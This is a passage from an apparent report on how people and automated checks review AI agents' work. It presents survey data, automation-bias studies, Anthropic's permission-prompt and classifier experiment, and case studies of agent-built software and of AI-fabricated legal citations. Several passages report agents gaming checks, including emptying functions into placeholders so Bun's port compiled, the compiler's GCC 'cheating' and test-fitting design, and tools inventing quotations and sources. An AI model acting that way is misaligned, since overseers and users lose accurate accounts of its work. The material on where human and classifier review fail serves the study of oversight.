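| Fixed rules | 42% |

Only 31 respondents answered this question, so 74% represents 23 teams. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, and this sample was not random because the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks. The question covered evaluation during development as well as checks on live work, so the figure does not mean that people read every output in 74% of systems.

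People also stepped in often while the agents worked. Of the 60 respondents who answered that question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The survey ended in October 2025, and newer agents may run longer.

The interviews help explain why people do so much of the checking. Teams building coding agents could compile the code and run tests, but most others had no quick way to tell whether a result was right. One team's agent helped clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, and the team often learned of a mistake only when an approval was late or money had been lost.

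Some teams combined the forms of review. In two cases, including the insurance agent, a model judge rated its confidence in each answer. Experts received the answers with low ratings, plus a random sample of those with high ratings. Without the sample, experts would not see wrong answers that the judge had rated highly.

### When output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company as its agents began to produce more than people could read. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

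The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI tools probably did not cause the whole increase. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same months, they estimated an increase of about 1.46 times. The company's total pull requests more than tripled, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

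| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1× | 2× |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment grew by about two thirds, so reviewers were doing more work than before but covering a smaller share of the output. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many as before without comment.

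Despite this, the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it gradually fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging a pull request labelled as AI-authored.

Much of the earlier human review may have caught little, so the company lost nothing by cutting it. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch. Or quality may have fallen in ways these measures don't show. A merge rate can't reveal poor review, because the reviewers decide what to merge. A faulty change may stay in place for months before anyone reverses it, and the data did not include service failures or how hard the code had become to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that they found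 no sudden drop in quality. To assess the reviews themselves, someone would have to examine a random sample of merged changes and count the defects that reviewers had missed.

The company is an unusual case because it had many new projects and no limits on its spending on AI tools. However, Lopopolo's team at OpenAI also reduced human review, making it optional.

Open-source projects show a smaller shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. It reports that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. This difference disappeared when the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for most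 of the gap.

When people do review an agent's code, they may take longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size. The number of review rounds did not change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

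### Automation bias

A person reviewing an agent's work can miss an error because the answer looks finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

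Expertise reduces reviewers' tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

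Other research is more reassuring about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Several of the nine paid online workers, who had little reason to think hard about their answers, to do unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The mammogram experiment is an exception, although its participants were reading test cases, so no patient depended on their answers.

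These experiments mostly concern single suggestions, but an agent's memo contains dozens of claims. If effort discourages people from correcting a single label, it may well discourage them from opening every source behind a long memo.

### Approving an agent's requests

Permission prompts strain attention more than most other forms of review because they interrupt the user so often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. People who repeatedly see the same kind of prompt may stop reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue.

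Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether users were paying attention, someone had to include a request they should have refused.

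Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It used a research company, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 89% of the same commands.

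In the published counts, the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to make the feature it was testing the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command deleted files. Developers may be more careful with their own code. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions at Anthropic, and the company called it "arguably" a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

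People did better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve each action accepted 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the agent's task and refused about 60%. This result is too far from Anthropic's 13.6% for a single figure to describe how well people review permission requests. How well they do probably depends on the number of prompts, how clearly the prompts describe the danger and what the person expects.

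*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without an approval prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often prompts prevented harm.

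Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be following the work as a whole instead of judging each command. That could be better supervision, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

### Making better use of a reviewer's time

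The maintainers in METR's study, who read one complete change at a time, found faults that the tests had missed, so these findings don't show that people are poor reviewers in general. People who favour human review argue that teams should ask for it less often and make each review easier.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for selective review using a model of a reviewer who tires. Beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions makes the system less safe, because dangerous actions arrive after the reviewer's attention has run out. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment with people, but it fits the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Attention doesn't explain the whole difference, since a plan gives the user more to disagree with, but the difference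 suggests that people do object when they see the whole approach before work begins.

Selective review depends on choosing the right cases, and people may choose badly. In the experiment on permission policies, some participants wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do without asking. Among the first 94 participants, this group blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who approved each action. He and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

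Smaller changes should be easier to review, because the reviewer can compare the whole change with its purpose. But at one company studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Splitting work too finely, however, produces more requests for approval and can make it harder to see how the parts fit together. A sensible unit is a change that a reviewer can judge without seeing the rest, such as a single tax rule with its tests.

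A checklist can direct attention to faults that are easy to miss in a fluent answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible remedies for automation bias, and a good checklist encourages it. The wording matters, because a reviewer can tick "sources checked" as automatically as a user clicks "allow". For the memo on the supply contract, the checklist could instead require the lawyer to write down the clause that gives the customer a right to damages, and she would find she had nothing to enter.

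A firm can also test its reviewers the way mutation testing tests a test suite. Each month, it could add a few entries with known errors to the accountant's queue, count how many she catches, and remove them all before they reach the ledger. If she catches a smaller share as the queue grows, she has more entries than she can review properly.

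## Case reports from software projects

Experiments usually test one check at a time, but real projects rely on many at once. Three large projects from 2026 show how checks work together: a C compiler, an internal product at OpenAI, and a new version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. The main account of each project comes from someone who led the work and whose employer sells the model that did it.

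### A C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes asking 16 agents to write a C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust. The compiler had to be able to build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks in early 2026, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost just under $20,000.

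Each agent worked in its own container, and no agent managed the others. An agent claimed a task by saving a small file that named the task, so that two agents would not take the same one. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the working environment, because agents given a faulty test will solve the wrong problem.

He began with existing compiler test suites, including one from GCC, an established compiler. Each agent worked on a different failing test. Once the new compiler passed 99% of the tests, the agents moved on to compiling open-source programs with it, such as the database SQLite.

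Carlini also adapted the test output to the agents. A long printout takes up space that a model needs for its task, so the harness printed only a few lines and saved the details to a log file. The log put the word ERROR and the reason for each error on the same line, so a single grep search returned both.

Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so by default each one ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, which let it recognise when a change had broken something, but different agents got different samples. If the samples are independent, 16 agents cover about 81% of the tests between them at 10% each and only about 15% at 1% each, so a project that uses such samples still needs regular full runs.

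### GCC as the oracle

Unlike the test suites, the Linux kernel did not divide into separate jobs, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

GCC can already build the kernel, so Carlini used it as an oracle. A compiler translates the kernel's source files one at a time, and another program then joins the results, which makes it possible to mix files from two compilers. The new harness worked as follows:

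1. It chose most of the files at random and compiled them with GCC. The new compiler took the rest.
2. It tested whether the combined kernel worked.
3. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the new compiler's share of the files.
4. If the kernel failed, the harness recompiled some of that share with GCC and tried again, to narrow down the fault.

Suppose the new compiler compiled 64 files, one of them wrongly. The harness could have GCC compile 32 of them instead. If the kernel then works, the faulty file is among those 32; otherwise it is among the other 32. Six such steps find the faulty file. Because each agent could start with a different random share of the files, the agents found different faults and could work in parallel again.

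Some pairs of files failed together but worked separately. Simple halving can miss these pairs, because the kernel works as soon as GCC compiles either file. Carlini also had to use delta debugging, which searches through combinations of files, to find them.

This is a variant of differential testing. Two correct compilers can translate the same file into different instructions, so the harness checked only whether the finished kernel worked. A mistranslated file could therefore pass if the test never ran the affected code.

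### What the compiler's tests missed

The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, but it met Carlini's original requirements only in part:

| What Carlini asked for | What the agents delivered |
|---|---|
| Able to compile the Linux kernel | A working Linux 6.9 on three types of processor, but on x86 GCC compiles an early start-up stage |
| No dependencies | No outside code except Rust's standard library, but it relies on GCC for that stage, and its own assembler and linker are still buggy |
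| Compatible with GCC | Builds many projects, but not all |
| Optimises the programs it compiles | Less efficient programs than GCC produces with all optimisation switched off |

Linux's start-up stage on x86 needs code for an old 16-bit mode. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes of this code, but Linux allows only 32, so the compiler uses GCC for this stage. Carlini calls this cheating. The kernel starts either way, so a test for a working kernel can't detect the use of GCC.

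Test results had also been a poor guide with the previous model, Opus 4.5, whose compiler passed large test suites but could not build any large real project.

Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with a gate that tested new commits and enforced the results more strictly. He still cites this problem as a reason he could not remove several of the remaining defects. A gate can block a change that breaks existing features, but the agent still has to find a change that leaves them working.

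Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code independently. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compares the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and considers that remarkable. But he found design choices that seemed intended to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. He expects the compiler to do poorly outside its test suite, and writes that its public list of bugs appears to confirm this.

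The compiler's good results on the held-out tests in *SpecBench* do not necessarily contradict Lattner's assessment. He was judging the design, which matters more for future changes than for the current pass rate.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collects objections to the claim that the agents worked alone. One critic points out that a person kept redesigning the tests and found a way forward when all 16 agents were stuck. Others note that although the agents had no internet access, the model had trained on existing compilers. Lattner considers it clear that the training data included GCC and LLVM. The $20,000 cost does not include Carlini's time. Anyone can check much of his account because the code and its full history are public.

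### An internal product at OpenAI

In late August 2025, Ryan Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started an empty project, with no older program to copy, and decided that no person would write any of the code. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product.

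The team's strictest rules concerned the structure of the code. According to Lopopolo, the code in each area of the product belongs to one of six layers, from basic data types to the screens that users see. Dependencies between layers can run in only one direction. Shared services, such as login, enter through a single interface. Custom linters reject code that breaks these rules, with a message explaining how to fix it.

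Other linters limit file size and enforce rules on names and logs. The team left Codex free to decide matters that the team considered less important. For example, Codex must check the form of data entering the program, but it can choose which tool to use.

Rules about merging were much looser, with few blocking gates and optional human review. The volume of code helps explain this. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and there were 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day on average. To review all of them, each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day, and probably more, since agents also rewrite and delete code.

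Codex reviewed its own changes, requested reviews from other agents and revised its work until they approved it. Agents also wrote the tests and the server checks, so the reviews, tests and checks could all miss the same errors.

The agents could gather evidence from the running product as well as from their own tests. Each agent could start a copy of the application, operate it in a browser and read its logs. Given a bug report, it could record a video of the failure, fix the fault and record a second video of the application working. This qualifies Böckeler's remark that the account included no verification of functionality. People also turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validated the results. Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults these checks found or missed, so an outsider can't tell how well they worked.

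### From review comment to rule

Codex copies patterns already in the code, including bad ones. At first, the team spent every Friday cleaning up the results. The cleanup could not keep pace with the agents, so the team began turning its corrections into lasting rules.

One of its rules prefers shared tools to helpers that an agent writes for a single use. Applied to the invoice program, such a rule might develop like this:

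1. A reviewer notices that an agent has written its own function for rounding amounts, although the project already has one. The comment corrects this one change.
2. After the same comment on another change, the team adds the rule to the project's documentation.
3. If agents still write their own versions, a linter rejects any rounding function outside the shared module and names the one to use.
4. A scheduled agent looks for older copies in the code and proposes small changes to remove them.

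Lopopolo reports that people can review most of these clean-up changes in under a minute, and that they then merge automatically.

The team had tried putting all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. The file left less room for the task, soon went out of date, and was hard to check with a program. The team cut it to about 100 lines that point to other documents. Linters now check that the documentation is current and properly linked, and an agent looks for passages that no longer match the code.

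Only some review comments can become linter rules. A linter can find a second rounding function, but not a screen that confuses users. A mistaken rule also does more damage than a mistaken comment, because the linter applies it to every change. Lopopolo doesn't report how often each fault occurred before and after the team added the rule, which the team would need to count to show that the rules work. He also writes that nobody yet knows how well the structure of a product written by agents will hold up over the years.

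### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun's programmers originally wrote it in Zig, where they had to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused memory leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May.

Sumner created Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. He now works for Anthropic and used one of its models before the model's public release. He also reports that Claude Code runs on Bun. Anthropic therefore owned the project, supplied the model and was one of Bun's main users.

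Up to 64 agents worked at once, and at public prices the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner asked for a close translation, not a redesign. He first spent about three hours with the model on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. The full translation had to pass three kinds of check:

| Check | What it caught | What got past it |
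|---|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | About 16,000 errors | Functions that agents had replaced with placeholders |
| Two model reviewers for each change | Faults in code that compiled | 19 known regressions |
| The existing test suite | Faults that made 972 test files fail | The same 19 regressions |

The placeholders appeared because agents took an instruction to make everything compile as permission to empty any function that didn't compile. The agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and writes that both habits stopped within a few hours.

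Each reviewing agent was a second copy of the model that saw the change without its author's reasoning and was told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a fault in code that passed memory to an outside library. Rust released the memory before the library had used it, so the library would have used memory that was no longer available and then released it a second time. Sumner doesn't report how many sound changes the reviewers wrongly criticised.

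The test suite was the most important of the three, because it defined what the finished program had to do. On Linux it contains over 60,000 tests, which together check about 1.4 million conditions. The tests are in TypeScript, so they work the same way whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. Within two days of the first run on the project's servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. By 14 May, every test passed on all six platforms.

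Sumner states that the team skipped or deleted no tests, and he checked by hand that the tests were running. Without that check, a perfect result could also have meant that an agent had disabled the failing tests.

### What the Bun tests missed

The 19 regressions were things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

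In one case, an assertion called a function that registers a file for automatic reloading. Zig runs that call in every version of the program. Rust runs it in the test version but removes the whole assertion, including the call, from the release version. Reloading therefore worked in the test version but failed for some users. To catch this kind of fault, a team has to run its tests on the version it releases.

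In another case, an agent set a limit to 64 instead of the original 2,048. This reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects had more than that. A comment above the limit described it as a stand-in until "Phase B". A text search for that phrase before the merge would have found the comment, though probably along with many harmless notes.

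Other problems concerned memory safety, where a program can have faults and still pass every test of its ordinary behaviour. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a report, filed within days of the merge, about a function that programmers could call as safe code but that could leave a reference to memory no longer in use. The proposed fix marked the function as unsafe, which warns programmers that Rust's compiler does not guarantee its safety. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which a model generated a week after the merge, proposed first repairing safe functions that were already wrong, then converting about 9,300 pieces of unsafe code to safe code, which would leave about 4,000 unsafe.

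Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough to justify merging a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Sumner also relied on two models that reviewed each change, and he read much of the code himself, though no person read all of it.

Kelley's objection is strongest for behaviour that the tests don't check. A port needs to reproduce the old program's behaviour, and a test suite can check that well even if it has missed bugs that both versions share. The 19 regressions show that the suite also missed some differences between the versions. After the merge, the team began continuously testing Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, with automatically generated inputs. This led to about 15 more pull requests.

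The count of 19 also dates from 8 July, before Sumner and colleagues announced *Bun 1.4*, the first stable release in Rust, on 20 August. Many people were already using the port by then, because Claude Code had included it since June. Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a text search on his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number that had not yet been released. A second search listed 563 source file names, including examples with Rust's usual ".rs" extension. These results confirm that the port was in use, but not that it worked well.

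There is better evidence that the Rust version fixed old problems. In Sumner's test, 2,000 repeated builds took up 6,745 megabytes of memory in the last Zig version and 609 in the Rust version. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, reports that when the same script ran on both versions to test for a leak, the leak occurred in the Zig version. In Sumner's post, a Prisma engineer says that the Rust version handled the company's problem cases perfectly.

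These comparisons test the finished product rather than the method used to produce it. Sumner's team also improved its tools for finding leaks after the merge, and Kelley argues that more engineering time could have removed the bugs from the Zig code. Kelley also had an interest in the dispute because Bun was a prominent project that used his language.

### What these cases can show without a comparison group

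In none of the three projects did a second team do the same work with different checks. The projects show that agents can produce software of this size, but not how often such attempts succeed. Companies are also more likely to publish an impressive success than an expensive failure. The claims about time saved are estimates. Lopopolo's team thinks its product took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand, and Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers a year.

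A single case can still disprove a general claim. The placeholders show that code can compile without doing its job, and the compiler's reliance on GCC shows that a working kernel does not prove that every requirement is met. It is harder to show from one case that a check caused a success. Layer rules may have kept OpenAI's product well organized, or Codex might have done almost as well without them.

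The clearest sign that a particular check helped comes from Carlini's project, where the agents were stuck on the kernel until he introduced GCC as the oracle partway through, which let them work in parallel again. The agents and the task were the same before and after. Still, one such change can't show how much the check would help elsewhere.

A team doing a port like Bun's could run a better test with little extra work. It could assign two reviewing agents to a random half of the 1,448 files to be translated and one to the rest, then count the faults that later turned up in each half.

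The projects also differed in what they could use as a source of right answers:

| Project | What existed before the agents started | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | A defined language and a working compiler, GCC | Mostly existing suites, with additions by Carlini |
| OpenAI's product | An empty project | Written by agents |
| Bun | A complete working version in Zig | An existing suite that ran on both versions |

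For the compiler and Bun, most questions about correct behaviour had been settled years earlier, so the agents had precise goals and outsiders could measure the result. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists the conditions for repeating the port as an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code well, and a willingness to spend heavily on the model. Lattner similarly finds that current systems do best when success is easy to verify.

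OpenAI's product shows that agents can also build something large without a reference program, but people had to specify along the way what such a program would have defined. Lopopolo writes that early progress was slow because the environment was underspecified. Outsiders are also less able to judge the correctness of this project than that of the others.

A reference program helps only where the new program should behave like the old one. Bun's team wanted to remove memory bugs in the Zig version, so matching that version's behavior could not show that the bugs were gone.

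## Case reports from law, consulting, accounting and research

A lawyer can look up a court decision and an accountant can compare a ledger with a bank statement, but a consultant who recommends a policy or a researcher who claims a discovery can often rely only on the judgement of other experts. Cases from 2025 and 2026 show how this affects people who use AI in such work.

Most known cases from law and consulting involve chat or drafting tools, not agents that were clearly working alone, and in some cases nobody established which tool produced the error. The cases still show which checks would have worked, because looking up an invented court decision reveals that it doesn't exist, whether an agent, a chatbot or a person wrote it.

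### Four questions about a legal citation

When a filing cites an authority, such as an earlier court decision or a statute, a reviewer can ask four questions:

| Question | What a program can do | What a lawyer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | Look up its name and reference number together | Whether an unmatched case is invented or only missing from the database |
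| Is the quotation exact? | Search the full text for the quoted words | Whether the surrounding text changes their meaning |
| Is it still good law? | Look up later decisions and amendments | Whether they affect the point at issue |
| Does it support the proposition? | Very little, though a model judge can flag doubtful claims | Whether the court decided what the filing claims |

Legal publishers sell citators, which list later decisions that mention a case. If a citator flags a decision as partly overruled by a higher court, a lawyer has to read the later case to find out whether the relevant part is still good law.

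### A real number for an invented case

*Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is a High Court of Justice judgment on two English cases in which lawyers put false citations before a court. In the first, a man challenged a council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. His barrister's written argument cited five court cases that do not exist.

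One of the citations had the reference number [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), which belongs to a different case, about a charity's business rates. A program that only checked whether the number existed would have passed the citation. To catch the error, it would also have had to compare the case name, just as a VAT lookup has to compare the business name with the one in the ledger.

The argument also included the claim that a section of the Housing Act "requires" councils to provide accommodation during a review, but the word in the section is "may". The claim was a paraphrase, so a quotation search could not have checked it, and someone had to read the statute to find the error.

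The barrister denied using AI for her research. The court saw two possible explanations, that she had cited fake cases deliberately or that she had used AI and her denial was untrue. It did not decide between them, and it referred her to her regulator. The council's solicitor had exposed the problem by trying to find the cases. The law centre that instructed the barrister had not usually checked such citations.

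In the second case, a man claimed £89.4 million from a bank. He had done legal research with publicly available AI tools, among other sources, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. A lookup would have caught those 18 but let the other 27 through, many of which did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument.

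### Real cases, invented quotations

*United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, concerns a brief that would have passed an existence check. A lawyer's staff member uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, which drafted the brief. The lawyer then spent six hours adding to the draft. The authorities that the court questioned were all real, but they did not contain three quotations that the brief attributed to them. An exact text search would have caught all three.

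The brief also misrepresented two earlier decisions about longer sentences for defendants who had led others in a crime. It said the court had reversed the increase in one case, when the court had upheld it. A program could flag that kind of contradiction if a database records the outcome of each decision. The other error was harder to detect, because a program that compared only outcomes would have missed it. The court had overturned the increase in that case, but because of how the lower court had counted participants. The brief claimed there was no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had admitted it.

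Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. Elrod is chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court. Some of the errors concerned the case's own documents. One quotation attributed to the opposing side's brief does not appear in it, and the lawyer denied that her opponent had served a motion, although it had. A check on a filing therefore needs access to the case file as well as to a legal database.

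Court staff can make the same mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a Mississippi federal judge that contained invented legislative text and statements from people who did not exist. A law clerk had drafted the order with an AI tool. A program could have checked the witnesses' names against the documents on file.

Elrod writes that AI errors are now often false quotations from real cases or false claims about them, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

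### Corrections that nobody checked

In a Louisiana case, a lawyer had a working check but did not repeat it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. Searching the decisions again after the correction would have found at least the missing quotations.

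Another mistake is to ask the tool that produced an error to verify it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case summarised in the High Court of Justice judgment, a lawyer who could not produce several decisions he had cited asked ChatGPT for summaries of them, and the summaries were also fabricated.

A lookup is still necessary even with better prompts. A British tax tribunal had suggested several ways to reduce the danger, including telling the tool not to answer when it is unsure. The High Court of Justice doubted that this would make much difference and called checking against an authoritative source the critical safeguard. The tribunal also suggested asking for the exact paragraph of a judgment, which at least makes it quicker for a person to check.

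### Counting the court cases

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, often called a hallucination. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587.

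The total can keep rising even as new cases become less common, partly because Charlotin also adds older decisions when he learns of them. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. The fall may reflect better checking or a delay in finding recent decisions.

These figures are not error rates, because nobody knows how many other filings used AI without a mistake, or with one that nobody noticed. The list is also a poor guide to which tools were used, since Vaquill found that the entries for 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers did not identify the tool.

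Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives approximate counts by type of error, from a time when the list had about 1,800 cases. It is a news outlet's summary and not a study, and one case can involve several types:

| Question that the citation fails | Approximate count |
|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | 1,500 |
| Is the quotation exact? | 500 |
| Is it still good law? | Over 45 |
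| Does it support the proposition? | 750 |

Social Science Space also found that, in entries up to December 2025, invented citations were the most common type of error. But these counts depend on what opponents and judges notice. Anyone can find out within minutes that a case does not exist, while a misleading use of a real case may go unnoticed unless someone reads the case. The count for outdated law may therefore be small because such errors are rare, or only because few people look for them.

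### What the courts require

The High Court of Justice held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or argue in court. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, just as a lawyer is responsible for a trainee's work.

The Sixth Circuit requires lawyers to verify both the citations and the propositions in a filing, which directly covers the first and fourth questions. It also expects them to examine every citation, so checking a random sample would not be enough. A new court rule in one US state is narrower. It requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. A lawyer could perhaps meet that wording with a lookup and a text search, but would still have the wider duty not to mislead the court.

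The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked the result. According to Elrod, the court dropped the idea because existing rules already required accurate filings.

A lawyer can ignore a written duty, just as an AI agent can ignore an instruction file. English regulators had published several warnings about AI before these cases, and the High Court of Justice concluded that guidance alone was not enough. A law firm could block each filing until a program has found every cited case and quotation and a named lawyer has recorded which paragraph supports each proposition.

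### A consulting report with invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. According to Malay Mail (2025), Deloitte's report cited non-existent publications by professors at Lund University and the University of Sydney. It also contained a false reference to a court decision.

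Accounts of the court reference differ. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* describes the case as fabricated. Particle.news' *Deloitte to Partially Refund Fee After AI Errors in Australian Welfare Review* describes a false quotation from a judge whose name Deloitte had misspelled. A lookup would have caught an invented case, but catching an invented quotation from a real case would have required a text search. Searching library catalogues and the professors' lists of work would have given reason to doubt the academic publications.

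Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors, which neither Deloitte nor its client had caught before publication. After a journalist passed on an academic's concerns, Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the department, asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day.

Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a "tool chain" based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the report. That description does not show whether the model worked as an agent. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", and agreed to refund part of its fee.

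According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the first correction concerned a small number of references and footnotes. DEWR published the corrected version in October 2025 and replaced it with another corrected version in February 2026. The second correction suggests that the first round of checking was incomplete, although the department did not explain in its notice what had changed.

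Deloitte said its recommendations did not need to change. That may be right, because much of the work reviewed the system's code and rules, which did not depend on academic sources. An expert would have to settle this, since a lookup can't. The expert would list each statement that relied on a false source, look for real evidence for it, and see which recommendations still followed. This is only one report, so it can't show how often consultants make such mistakes.

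### Books that must balance

Accountants can run some checks without finding the right document in a database, because separate records of the same money should agree. Suppose an agent has to enter 50 invoices. Before it starts, a clerk counts them and adds up their amounts, which come to 84,310.00. These two figures are control totals. Afterwards, a program finds 49 entries worth 82,870.00. The agent has missed one invoice, and the difference shows that it was for 1,440.00.

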